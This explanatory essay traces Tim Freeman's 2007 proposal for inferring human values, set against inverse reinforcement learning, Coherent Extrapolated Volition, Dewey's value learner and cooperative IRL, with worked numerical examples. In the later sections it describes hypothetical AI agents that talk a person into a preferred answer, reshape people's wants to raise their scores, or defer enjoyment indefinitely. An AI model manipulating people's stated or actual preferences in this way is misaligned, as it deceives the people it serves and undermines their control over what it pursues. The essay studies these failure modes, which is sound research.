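# Tim Freeman's 2007 proposal for inferring human values, compared with value learning before and since

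## Learning goals from people before 2007

In 2007, Tim Freeman, a participant in SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI, published the paper "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence" with accompanying code. In the post *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman (2007) described a machine that looks for the simplest explanations of what each person wants and then acts on a weighted average of those wants.

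Building an AI that learns what people value from evidence, instead of writing its goal by hand, is now called value learning. The worry about handwritten goals is that people leave things out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. When Freeman wrote, machine-learning researchers already had equations for inferring a single agent's goals from its behaviour, and Yudkowsky had a proposal that covered all of humanity but contained almost no equations.

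### Utilities, rewards and policies

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For an office worker who eats lunch each day in either the park or the canteen, a week of five park lunches might get 50 and a week of five canteen lunches 20.

A reward function is the counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The function gives a number to each state or action (say 10 for a lunch in the park and 4 for one in the canteen), and the numbers add up over time. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. The worker's policy is "wherever you ate today, eat in the park tomorrow".

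Researchers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a park lunch worth 10 counts for 9 today if it happens tomorrow and 8.1 if it happens the day after. The value of a state is the discounted total of the rewards from that state onwards.

Only comparisons between the numbers affect what the worker does, so if they were all doubled, or 3 were added to each, the worker would still head for the park. This is harmless with one worker but becomes a problem when somebody wants to add one worker's numbers to another's.

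### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in a three-page conference text, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. The idea was never only about machines, since Russell's references include work on foraging bees, the point at which a horse breaks from a trot into a gallop, and firms' demand for labour.

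Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had precursors in control theory and economics. Rudolf Kalman asked how to recover the objective behind a controller for a simple class of systems, a problem that Ramachandran and Amir credit Boyd and colleagues with solving in 1994. Economists used revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. According to AIhub, an online outlet for AI research, work on eliciting preferences typically deals with one-step decisions, while IRL deals with long sequences of them.

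The mathematics arrived with Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Number the states, and write the reward function as a column R with one entry per state. Call whatever the observed policy does in a given state "action 1". The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

- P₁ is a table of probabilities. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that action 1, taken in state i, leads to state j. Pₐ is the same table for action a.
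- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and γ is the discount factor.
- The "≥ 0" applies to every entry of the resulting column, so there is one inequality per state.

The block (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state. A state's value V is the reward there plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent goes next, so V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives the block. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) notes. With V in place of the block, the condition becomes (P₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0, which means that, on average, the agent's action leads to states at least as valuable as any other action would. The reward for the present state drops out of the comparison because it is the same whichever action the agent takes. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition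 in a few lines from the definition of an optimal policy. According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the inequalities are strict exactly when no other policy is equally good.

In the lunch example, suppose the rewards are 10 for the park and 4 for the canteen, with γ = 0.9. Being in the park is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and being in the canteen today and the park every day after is worth 4 + 0.9 × 100 = 94. The observed action leads to the park and the alternative leads to the canteen, so the condition is 100 − 94 = 6 ≥ 0, which holds. For any γ, the condition simplifies to R(park) ≥ R(canteen). Rewards of 10 and 4 therefore satisfy it, as do 1,000 and 4, 0 and −5, and 7 and 7.

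Rewards of zero and zero also pass, both in the lunch example and in general. If every entry of R is zero, the left-hand side is zero for any environment and policy, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. The intuitive reason, given in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is that every policy is equally good for an agent that cares about nothing. An indifferent agent may therefore happen to behave just like one that cares, so any algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference must misjudge some agents that do care.

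Excluding the zero reward does not solve the problem. In 1999, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* described a family of changes to the rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. The rewards can be rescaled, or each state can be assigned an arbitrary number and each move given an extra reward equal to the new state's number minus the old state's. For example, if the worker gets an extra reward of 3 for every walk from the canteen to the park and loses 3 for every walk back, a round trip adds nothing to the total reward, ignoring discounting.

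It matters which reward is the true one because rewards that explain years of park lunches equally well can lead to different choices when the world changes. Suppose the park closes and a café opens, and the worker's reward for the café is 0. A worker with rewards of 1 for the park and 0 for the canteen is now indifferent between the canteen and the café. A worker with rewards of 0 for the park and −5 for the canteen, who went to the park only to avoid the canteen, will choose the café.

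In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell name degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards that fit, as a key issue in every case they treat. From the rewards that fit, they chose the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They capped the size of the rewards, since the margin could otherwise grow without limit. They also added a penalty that grows with the total size of the rewards, so larger rewards are chosen only if they widen the margin enough to offset it. The resulting problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming.

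It is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it is not evidence about the agent. Suppose the lunch rewards can range from −10 to 10. Across the two states, the total margin grows by 2 for each unit of distance between the rewards. A penalty below 2 per unit of reward size therefore gives rewards of 10 and −10, which implies that the worker loathes the canteen, though nobody observed this. A penalty above 2 sets both rewards to zero, and no penalty recovers the original rewards of 10 and 4.

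These problems don't matter for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used IRL to learn tasks from an expert. They proved that the learner performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. An apprentice doing the same job in the same surroundings can therefore be wrong about why the job is worth doing, but a machine that is supposed to do new things on people's behalf needs to know why those things are worth doing.

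### A probability for each reward

Ramachandran and Amir presented their paper in Hyderabad in January 2007. They gave every reward function a probability instead of selecting one. The observer assigns these probabilities before seeing any behaviour (the prior) and updates them by Bayes' theorem as the agent acts.

The update needs a figure for how likely each action is under each reward. Here they dropped the assumption that the agent always gets it right:

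Pr(a in state s, given R) = exp(α·Q(s, a)) / Z

Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward that the agent would collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Z makes the probabilities of all the available actions sum to 1. The number α represents confidence in the agent's competence. At α = 0, the agent picks at random. At positive values, it is more likely to pick better actions but can still pick worse ones, and its choices get closer to optimal as α grows.

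This example treats each lunch as a separate choice, so Q is just the reward for that lunch, and sets α = 1. It compares three hypotheses with equal priors: the worker prefers the park (reward 1 for the park, 0 for the canteen), prefers the canteen (0 and 1), or does not care (0 and 0). A worker who prefers the park goes there with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. The probability is 0.27 for a worker who prefers the canteen and 0.5 for one who does not care. After one lunch in the park, the probabilities of the three hypotheses are about 49%, 18% and 33%. After ten lunches, nine of them in the park, they are about 94%, 0.03% and 6%.

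The earlier method required the worker to be perfect, so the single canteen lunch would have refuted "prefers the park". Here it only makes that hypothesis less probable. The all-zero reward, which no behaviour could count against before, also becomes less probable, because an indifferent worker would be expected to split lunches between the park and the canteen. However, the formula contains α and the rewards only as a product, so a careful worker with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences produce the same pattern of lunches. Unless the observer knows α from another source, the observer cannot tell how strong a preference is.

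The choice of prior also affects which reward is inferred. Ramachandran and Amir discuss a uniform prior, priors under which most states have almost no reward, and one for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards. They prove that when the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm picks the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero, so its tie-breaker was equivalent to a prior. They also show that an apprentice can minimise expected loss by averaging the reward functions, weighted by probability, and acting optimally for that average.

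Their experiments used random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated agent. One had stopped learning slightly short of the best policy, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and its policies lost less reward. This is decent evidence that the method works when the agent makes mistakes, but weaker evidence that it would work for people, whose mistakes need not be occasional random lapses from a fixed goal.

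### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 text starts from a mistake that isn't random. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. An observer who applied the formula above and assumed that Fred knew what the boxes held would conclude that Fred does not much care for diamonds. Russell's definition, which includes measurements of sensory inputs, at least leaves room for asking what Fred could have known. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, and that giving him box A is not really helping him.

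Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), a proposal Freeman later criticised, extends this from Fred to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on that. In principle, it would model each person's mind in as much detail as the question requires, and estimate what they would say after learning new things, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years.

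The diamond example shows the effect of more knowledge. More thought would help someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would prefer a simple one after another week of thinking. The extrapolation also makes people more like who they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but a look inside Fred's mind shows that his motive is hatred, which he thinks is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, the model has people grow up together and influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone.

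"Coherent" refers to the agreement the AI finds when it compares these volitions. Yudkowsky calls a volition spread if it is unpredictable and muddled if it contradicts itself. Its distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Coherence requires strong agreement among many people whose volitions on the matter are neither spread nor muddled, and no strong disagreement. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so coherence is not a majority vote. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about. If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the AI should not force an answer, and the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

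It is unclear how firmly he held these rules. Later in the same document he makes the ones about coherence and influence optional, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the starting design. CEV was to be only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking humanity what procedure it wants, and the answer could be to end CEV itself. He refused to start from each person's separate wishes for the same reason. He argued that a collective procedure can hand power to individuals, but an individual one could never be reversed. He accepted that an extrapolated majority might do terrible things to a minority, and suggested a possible safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

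Yudkowsky's proposal leaves nearly everything unspecified, and he acknowledges this: "This says what I currently want. It doesn't say how to do it." He describes the step from a brain to a volition as "something complicated". He calls spread, muddle and distance ad hoc, and gives no unit in which the AI could weigh one person's strong wish against another's mild one. He does not settle how far to extrapolate, or how to model people accurately without the models becoming conscious. He also doubts that human values take the form IRL assumes, writing that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions".

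Members of Freeman's mailing list were actively discussing the proposal. Yudkowsky announced there that anyone who wanted to argue about what CEV would output must first donate to his employer, the Singularity Institute. A $10 donation paid for 48 hours of arguing, and $1,000 paid for a pass until the Singularity. People could still point out problems without donating.

### The order of dates

Russell posed the IRL problem in July 1998, and Ng and Russell presented their algorithms in the summer of 2000. Freeman was defending his paper on SL4 on 21 November 2007. IRL predates his proposal by seven to nine years, and even Bayesian IRL, the version closest to his idea of weighing many explanations of a person's behaviour, predates it by ten months. Freeman can therefore be a precursor of value learning for advanced AI, but not of IRL.

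We can't tell from dates alone what Freeman had read, and his November post mentions no work on IRL. Ramachandran and Amir also had very different uses in mind from his: poker programs that exploit an opponent's quirks, models of how animals learn, and apprentices that pick up a skill. They allowed for evidence from several experts, but not for several people who want different things from the same machine. CEV did address that situation, but it had no algorithm.

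## Freeman's proposal and the debate over it, 2007 to 2011

Freeman's paper was hard to follow, and he knew it. Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, quoted his own earlier warning that it needed revision and had not yet made sense to anyone he hadn't explained it to personally. Two members of SL4, Wei Dai and Joshua Fox, questioned him about it anyway, and his answers set out the main steps:

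1. The AI observes how people behave and comes up with many possible explanations. Each one covers everybody at once and includes a physics, an estimate of each person's state of mind, the beliefs that follow from that state, and each person's utilities.
2. It gives every explanation a starting probability using a speed prior, which favours short programs that run fast.
3. It ignores explanations in which anyone's utility falls outside a fixed range of whole numbers.
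4. It combines the estimated utilities into a single score, with one weight for helping a person and another for harming them.
5. It searches for the plan with the best score up to a fixed date, the time horizon.

### From behaviour to wants

The proposal depends heavily on the speed prior, because any behaviour can be explained by some utility function. In 2011 Freeman gave the example of a person with a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03 pm on 8 October 2011. Explaining every sneeze this way requires a separate entry for each one, so the program is long and has a low probability. A program in which the person has a cold is shorter and explains all the sneezes.

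Ramachandran and Amir's observer infers only a reward function. Freeman's AI also infers beliefs, so it could conclude that Fred asked for box A because he thought the diamond was in it.

Wei Dai worried that accounting for beliefs would lead the AI into circular reasoning. Suppose someone says "please get an apple for me". The AI could pick one or buy one from any of several shops. What the speaker wants from the request depends on what they expect the AI to do, which depends on how the AI will interpret the request, which depends on what it thinks the speaker expects. Freeman replied that this reasoning would stop early. Each explanation has a component that takes the speaker's state of mind and returns their beliefs, including what they think the AI will do. Any further rounds of this reasoning have to happen inside that component, and the preference for simple explanations keeps them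 few.

So the algorithm gives a definite answer. Freeman couldn't say what it was, because it depends on the past behaviour of the speaker and everyone else, and he didn't have the brainpower to run the algorithm himself. Having a definite answer resolves the circularity, but it leaves open the practical question of whether the algorithm would choose the right apple.

In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) thought the scheme came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. But he saw no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour. He said the source code, which he hadn't read, might contain one. Freeman partly explains this in his answers to Wei Dai, where the utilities are whatever numbers appear in the most probable explanations.

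People also make mistakes, and Freeman knew that they don't maximise a utility function. In 2011 he defended modelling them as if they did, arguing that an AI can't help people get what they want unless it models them as wanting something, and as making mistakes when they act otherwise. He asked how anyone would extract "what you want" from a different model of the mind without first turning it into a utility function. The challenge is fair, but under his proposal the speed prior determines what counts as a mistake. Whether a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants the cigarettes or is making a mistake would depend on which explanation gives the shorter, faster program.

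### One scale for everybody

Wei Dai also objected that rescaling one person's utilities leaves their behaviour unchanged, so there is no obvious way to average those utilities with somebody else's. Freeman answered that in his code a utility is a whole number with a limited number of bits. With ten bits, it runs from 0 to 1023. Doubling a utility of 800 gives 1600, which doesn't fit, so the explanation with the doubled utilities fails and drops out of the result.

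This narrows the choice of scale but does not settle it. If the AI knows only that the worker always eats lunch in the park and never in the canteen, any two whole numbers from 0 to 1023 fit, provided the park gets the larger one. That leaves 523,776 pairs, from 1 for the park and 0 for the canteen up to 1023 and 0. A worker with the first pair barely counts in the average, while one with the last pair counts as much as anybody can. Both would behave identically, so the choice between pairs again depends on the prior, and it is hard to see why a program's length and speed should reflect how much someone cares about where they eat lunch.

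Freeman argued that a method for comparing different people's utilities must exist because people make such comparisons all the time. His example was that he wants to be alive tomorrow, Wei Dai probably wants to eat dinner tomorrow, and everyone will agree that the first desire is greater. He said that if humans can make these comparisons, then by the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a computer can carry out any procedure) there is an algorithm for making them.

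In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that even utilities with meaningful distances between them can't be compared across people unless the scale has a top and a bottom. Without them, the distance above and below any option is infinite for everyone. Freeman was therefore right to insist on a bound. But Hausman sees little reason to think that everyday comparisons are about how well people's preferences are satisfied. They may instead be about how well people's lives are going, in which case the dinner example doesn't show that anyone can compare preferences.

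The bound was also meant to limit the influence of enormous promises. If Heaven can be worth at most 1023, a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth about 0.001, less than an apple worth 1. Freeman later argued against Yudkowsky that unbounded utilities allow numbers too large to represent with all the matter in existence. He added that people's heads are limited in size, so a bound excludes nothing they could want.

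It is only a partial fix, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of Heaven would still be worth about 10, more than the apple. Freeman found it hard to predict what the AI would do if Heaven and Hell entered into a decision about buying apples. Peter didn't count this as a fault, because people reason badly about tiny probabilities and he thought they were more likely than a rational AI to be wrong about Pascal's Wager.

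### Compassion and respect

The compassion coefficient, c, is the weight the AI gives to a person's gain, and the respect coefficient, r, is the weight it gives to a person's loss. If an act changes someone's utility by Δ, the AI adds c × Δ to the act's score when Δ is positive and r × Δ when Δ is negative.

Suppose c is 1 and r is 10. An act that gives one person 50 and takes 10 from another scores 50 − 100 = −50, so the AI doesn't do it. If both weights are 1, the same act scores +40 and the AI does it.

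Joshua Fox saw no need for two weights, since the AI could weight some people's utility more heavily than others'. Freeman replied that an AI with equal coefficients would behave like Robin Hood, taking money or even an internal organ from one person whenever somebody else needs it a little more. Well-informed people who value their high status would want to get rid of such an AI, and Freeman wanted to avoid that fight. Weighting people differently also can't replace the two weights. To stop the AI from taking 10 units of utility from Ann to give Ben 50, Ann's weight has to be more than five times Ben's, but then the AI will readily take from Ben to benefit Ann.

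Very high respect also causes problems, because almost everything anyone does harms somebody slightly. Freeman noted that his own metabolism uses up oxygen that others could breathe, and that an AI with respect but no compassion would probably kill itself to spare them if it had a similar metabolism. Negative coefficients would make the AI unfriendly. He thought the consequences of setting respect below compassion were hard to understand, and he saw no use for such a setting.

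Freeman wanted the ratio high enough that the vast majority of people would be no worse off if someone built the AI and it worked as designed. He also wanted it low enough that the AI would still try to prevent most violent crime. He guessed about 10. To get the right number, he said, one would have to show the AI videos of violent crime and compare its estimates of the victims' losses and the perpetrators' gains.

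Freeman's rough definition leaves open what losses are measured from, but the crime test shows which baseline he was using. If the AI compared the world after an act with the world before it, an assault would be a loss to the victim, and more respect would make the AI more likely to stop it. Freeman expected more respect to make the AI less likely to stop it. He must therefore have been comparing the act with what would happen if the AI did nothing, so that a rescue is a gain for the victim and a loss for the thwarted attacker. At a ratio of 10, where losses count ten times as much as gains, the AI stops an assault that would cost the victim 300 and give the attacker 20 (300 − 200 = +100). It allows the same assault if the attacker would gain 40 (300 − 400 = −100), so victims get less protection from attackers who enjoy violence more.

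"Doing nothing" is also hard to define once people rely on the AI. Suppose it delivers insulin to someone every week. If doing nothing means switching itself off, each delivery counts as a gain, with a weight of 1, and the AI may divert the insulin to anyone who would benefit slightly more. If doing nothing means carrying on as usual, diverting the insulin counts as a loss to that person, with a weight of 10.

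The score also depends on where one act ends and the next begins, a problem Fox raised. Suppose the AI takes an apple worth 8 to a customer and 3 to the grocer. Taking it scores 8 − (10 × 3) = −22, so an AI that scored each step separately would never take the apple. But if the customer then pays with money worth 2 to him and 4 to the grocer, both gain, and the whole exchange scores 6 + 1 = +7.

Peter thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the AI pays the grocer. If property rights are good for people, an AI that understands people's utilities will work that out. If they aren't, and other checks show that the AI is serving people well, he saw no reason to reject whatever it found instead. He thought Freeman was adjusting parameters until familiar cases came out right, when a general solution would do better in conditions nobody has imagined. This criticism applies to tuning a number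 on crime videos. But Freeman also had a political reason for the respect coefficient. He wanted to give people who are doing well less reason to fight the AI, and a plain sum of utilities doesn't offer them that assurance.

### When the AI stops counting

Fox suggested that discounting the future exponentially might resolve the awkward questions about horizons and time periods. Freeman agreed that it would remove some odd behaviour but pointed out that it would add more. Suppose the AI discounts utility by 10% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year, and a unit of utility always costs a dollar. A hundred dollars buys 100 units today. Invested for a year, it buys 120 units, which count as 108 after discounting. After ten years, the discounted value is about 216. The AI therefore keeps putting off everyone's enjoyment until circumstances change, which the people it is supposed to serve might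 not like.

He also didn't know how to limit the AI's search for plans without a finite horizon. He mentioned that the AI could infer how people discount time along with their utilities. That looks like the better idea, because a fixed horizon doesn't remove the incentive to wait. On the same assumptions, an AI that doesn't discount has even more reason to save, at least until the horizon gets close.

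Another worry about a horizon is that the AI won't care what happens afterwards. Freeman told Yudkowsky that this was less serious than it seemed. People don't want to live in a galaxy that will explode in a year, he argued, so an AI that only counts outcomes over the next 1,000 years will make sure that the galaxy doesn't explode a year later. This reasoning applies to dangers that the people alive at the horizon care about, but the AI would have little reason to prevent slower ones that they would ignore.

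### Alice, Bob and the cookie

By 2011 Freeman was calling SL4 moribund and defending his ideas on another forum. There he fixed the ends of the utility scale at 0, for "you and all your friends and relatives getting tortured to death", and 1, for getting everything you want. He didn't think one could compare utilities between arbitrary rational agents, but he thought these extremes were roughly the same for all humans.

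A participant called Vaniver asked about people who get their way by caring about everything more than others do, and who lose their temper when refused. Philosophers call the extreme case a utility monster, a being whose wants are so strong that an AI adding up utilities would sacrifice everyone else to it. Freeman replied that nobody can care more about everything if utilities are measured on a fixed scale. Someone who cares more about one thing has to care less about another, and will eventually lose out.

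To show this, he invented Alice, who is fixated on a cookie. Her utility is 1 when she has everything she wants, 0.1 without the cookie, and 0.05 if she dies. Bob is normal, except that he doesn't like Alice. His utility is 1 when he has everything he wants, 0.8 without a cookie, and 0.9 if he has no cookie but Alice is dead.

- If there is one cookie, giving it to Alice yields 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and giving it to Bob yields 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Alice gets it.
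- If there is no cookie, leaving Alice alive yields 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and killing her yields 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. The AI kills her.

Alice's fixation on getting a cookie takes up so much of her utility range that her wish to live counts for less than Bob's irritation. Another problem Freeman noticed is that the AI should prefer a coin toss between death and a cookie, which is worth 0.525 to Alice on average, to leaving her safe without a cookie, which is worth 0.1.

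These sums give gains and losses the same weight. Freeman's respect coefficient of 10 would have saved Alice, since killing her would then score 0.1 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.4. Any coefficient above 2 would have been enough. It wouldn't have stopped the coin toss, which still scores 0.45 − 0.25 = +0.2 when the possible loss is multiplied by 10. The scale causes the problem, because it treats anyone who strongly wants one thing as caring little about everything else.

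When someone asked how to add two people's utilities, Freeman wrote, "They are numbers. Add them." Another commenter replied that the air pressure in a room and the price of silver are numbers too. Freeman objected, correctly, that he had proposed a way to put the utilities on a common scale, though his own example counts against that method.

Freeman was less worried about equal weights than he had been in 2007, when he expected the winners of status contests to want to get rid of an AI that used them. Asked whether the AI would make everyone's status equal, he said that people hate losing, so Alice would lose more utility from a drop in status than Bob would gain from a rise, and the AI would not intervene. In this argument, people's own dislike of losses serves the same purpose as the respect coefficient.

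One person raised an issue beyond the arithmetic, and suggested that people's wants may form only in response to a situation. If Alice and Bob are asked to share a cookie, Alice will throw a tantrum to get her way. But if each is offered a small cookie made to order, both are pleased and don't notice that each is eating half the dough. An AI that aims for high scores would then have a reason to influence people's wants as well as satisfy them. Freeman had found the conversation unrewarding and had already said he would leave it.

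### Fred, Steve and extrapolation

Freeman objected to the extrapolation in Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He wanted to give people now alive what they want now. Yudkowsky's AI would refuse to help Fred kill Steve because an extrapolated Fred wouldn't want it. Freeman thought it should refuse because "Steve wants to live more than Fred wants to kill him". He argued that Steve's present wish is more reliable than a hope about what an extrapolated Fred would want.

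Under the 2007 weights, the AI would refuse to help Fred kill Steve, but it might not stop him. Suppose Steve's life is worth 900 to him and the killing is worth 100 to Fred. Helping Fred scores 100 − 9,000 = −8,900, and stopping him scores 900 − 1,000 = −100. Both scores are negative, so the AI would do nothing. It would intervene only if Steve's wish to live were more than ten times as strong as Fred's wish to kill him.

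A commenter raised the utility monster again, asking what happens if somebody wants to kill you more than you want to live. The commenter said that putting everyone on the same scale would help, but that the AI might then favour creating as many beings as possible, however poor their lives. Freeman agreed about the scale and proposed a rule against people who build minds to manipulate the AI. At first, the AI would care about everyone who is genetically human. Once it found a mind that somebody had deliberately built with distorted wants, anyone created from just before the manipulation began onward would start with a weight of 0. Parents could give their children some of their own weight, but nobody could take it back. If two parents with a weight of 1 each produced 1,000 such children, the whole family would still have a total weight of 2.

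The rule blocks the manipulation, but it also leaves children with no weight of their own if their parents give them none. Freeman accepted this because the AI would still care about the parents, who would probably care about their child. This reasoning does not cover children whose parents don't care about them.

Freeman was also willing to start with unequal weights. An AI that weights everyone equally gives nobody a special reason to help build it, so he suggested giving more weight to those who help. Another commenter thought there was little to gain from this, since human preferences are mostly compatible and satisfying everyone else would take very few resources. Freeman agreed that this was true of most people once the AI is powerful. But he thought narcissists might want unlimited adoration, and that while the AI was still weak, an organisation short of money might reward its helpers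 with extra weight.

One commenter compared extrapolation to growing up, arguing that adults do many things their younger selves would have rejected, and that it isn't clear a seven-year-old would be wise to refuse puberty. Freeman answered that adulthood is a familiar state that many people have reached, while nobody except possibly the AI knows anything about the state at the end of an extrapolation. He put the burden of proof on supporters of extrapolation and asked them for one concrete problem that only extrapolation solves.

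Two replies tried to supply one. The first, written months later, was that people's wishes contradict each other and some conflicts allow no compromise. If Fred and Steve disagree about whether Steve should live, Freeman's plan would deny Fred his wish. If humans are similar enough, their extrapolated wishes might agree, and the AI could then satisfy both. But it is far from certain that humans are that similar, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent.

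The other reply was about religion. Whichever religion is true, if any, most people believe in a false one, and many want its laws enforced. They would presumably also agree that an AI shouldn't enforce the laws of a false religion. This example is closer to what Freeman asked for. Outvoting Fred protects Steve, but when most people share a mistake, a weighted average of their present wants will reflect that mistake.

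## Value learners and assistance games, 2011 to 2026

In 2011, the year Freeman left that discussion, Daniel Dewey published "Learning What to Value". Dewey argued against building a very intelligent AI by reinforcement learning. Such an AI's only goal would be to collect reward, so people would have to make sure that it could never get any without doing what they want. He instead proposed a "value learner", an agent that starts out unsure which utility function to maximise and looks for evidence about which is right. *Value learning*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, compares this agent to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power.

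In simplified notation, the agent picks the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × [Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)]

- h is a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes up to a final date. P(h | a) is the chance of that history if the agent does a now.
- U is a candidate utility function, and U(h) is the number it gives to the history.
- P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, judging by the evidence in h.

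Suppose the agent has to book lunch for the office worker. It assigns a 70% probability to the park being worth 10 to the worker and the canteen 0, and a 30% probability to the reverse. Booking the park straight away has an expected score of 7. If the agent can ask first and the worker answers truthfully, it always makes the right booking, so asking has an expected score of 10. The agent asks without being programmed to ask questions, because the formula scores each history using the evidence that the history would contain.

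Freeman's AI also averages over possibilities, but it uses a single speed prior for both facts and utilities. Dewey separates the probability of a history from the probability of a utility function, and leaves the designer to supply the second. His version is easier to reason about, but most of the difficulty is in choosing the probabilities he leaves to the designer. His formula also doesn't mention people, so a designer who wanted to serve everybody would have to add up people's utilities within each U, and would face the same problem as in the example of Alice, Bob and the cookie.

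A badly chosen P(U | h) can give the agent a reason to tamper with the evidence. Suppose P(U | h) depends only on what the worker says, and the park is so far away that a lunch there is worth 6 to a park-lover, while a canteen lunch is worth 10 to a canteen-lover. Asking an honest question scores 7.2 on average, but talking the worker into saying "canteen" scores 10. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied this kind of manipulation and found a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, although nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that kind. The natural safeguard is for the agent to treat the worker's taste as a fact that talking can reveal but not change, so that it can't expect to gain by pushing for one answer.

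An AI might also change people until they are easy to please. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) deals with this by having the AI evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time, so that people as they were before the change can judge it. Freeman similarly insisted on what people want now, though Hibbard also wanted AI systems to adapt as humanity's values evolve.

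### Objections from a survey

Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) reviewed many proposals for making advanced AI safe. Its discussion of value learning opens with Freeman. Its one-sentence description of his algorithm leaves out the respect coefficient, which he had worked hard to defend.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's objections apply to both Freeman and Dewey. People's desires change over time. They also break the rules that a utility function has to obey. If someone prefers the park to the canteen, the canteen to the café and the café to the park, no assignment of utilities to the three places can match those preferences. A learner could treat such choices as random errors in following a true utility function, as Ramachandran and Amir's formula does, but Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that this describes people accurately. Several competing systems seem to drive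 human decisions, and only some resemble utility functions. People also have desires about their own desires. For example, a drug addict may want the drug but also want not to want it.

Freeman's scheme can handle some of this. His explanations are programs, so in principle one could let a person's utilities change with age, though it would be longer. He had already decided to count inconsistent choices as mistakes. The addict is a harder case. If the addict flushes the drugs down the toilet on Monday and buys more on Tuesday, a program can reproduce both acts without determining which one the AI should help with.

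Because people have second-order wants, Sotala and Yampolskiy also considered extrapolated values and CEV, which they thought raised different problems. Modelling how everyone's values would develop might take an enormous amount of computing, and the AI would have to behave safely in the meantime. There might also be several valid ways to extrapolate, with no objective grounds for choosing one. They still concluded that value learning was among the most important approaches to work on, because none of the other proposals that start from an ethical theory seemed to account properly for the complexity of human values.

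### Assistance games

Someone who wants a machine to learn their preferences can help it learn, not just act as usual while it watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Dragan and Russell, made the human a player in a game with the robot.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) identified two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a person's reward function and then giving that function to a robot. First, a robot that watched people in the morning would learn to seek coffee for itself rather than for them. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the human's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes the person is doing the task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to do it. A good teacher would also show the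 robot where the spare supplies are and explain what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a number or set of numbers θ determines the reward function and is fixed at the start. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They share the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

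Their example is about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She can make two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot expects her to do whatever is best on her own turn:

- If she makes two staples, she gets 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9.
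- If she makes one of each, she gets 1.00. The robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

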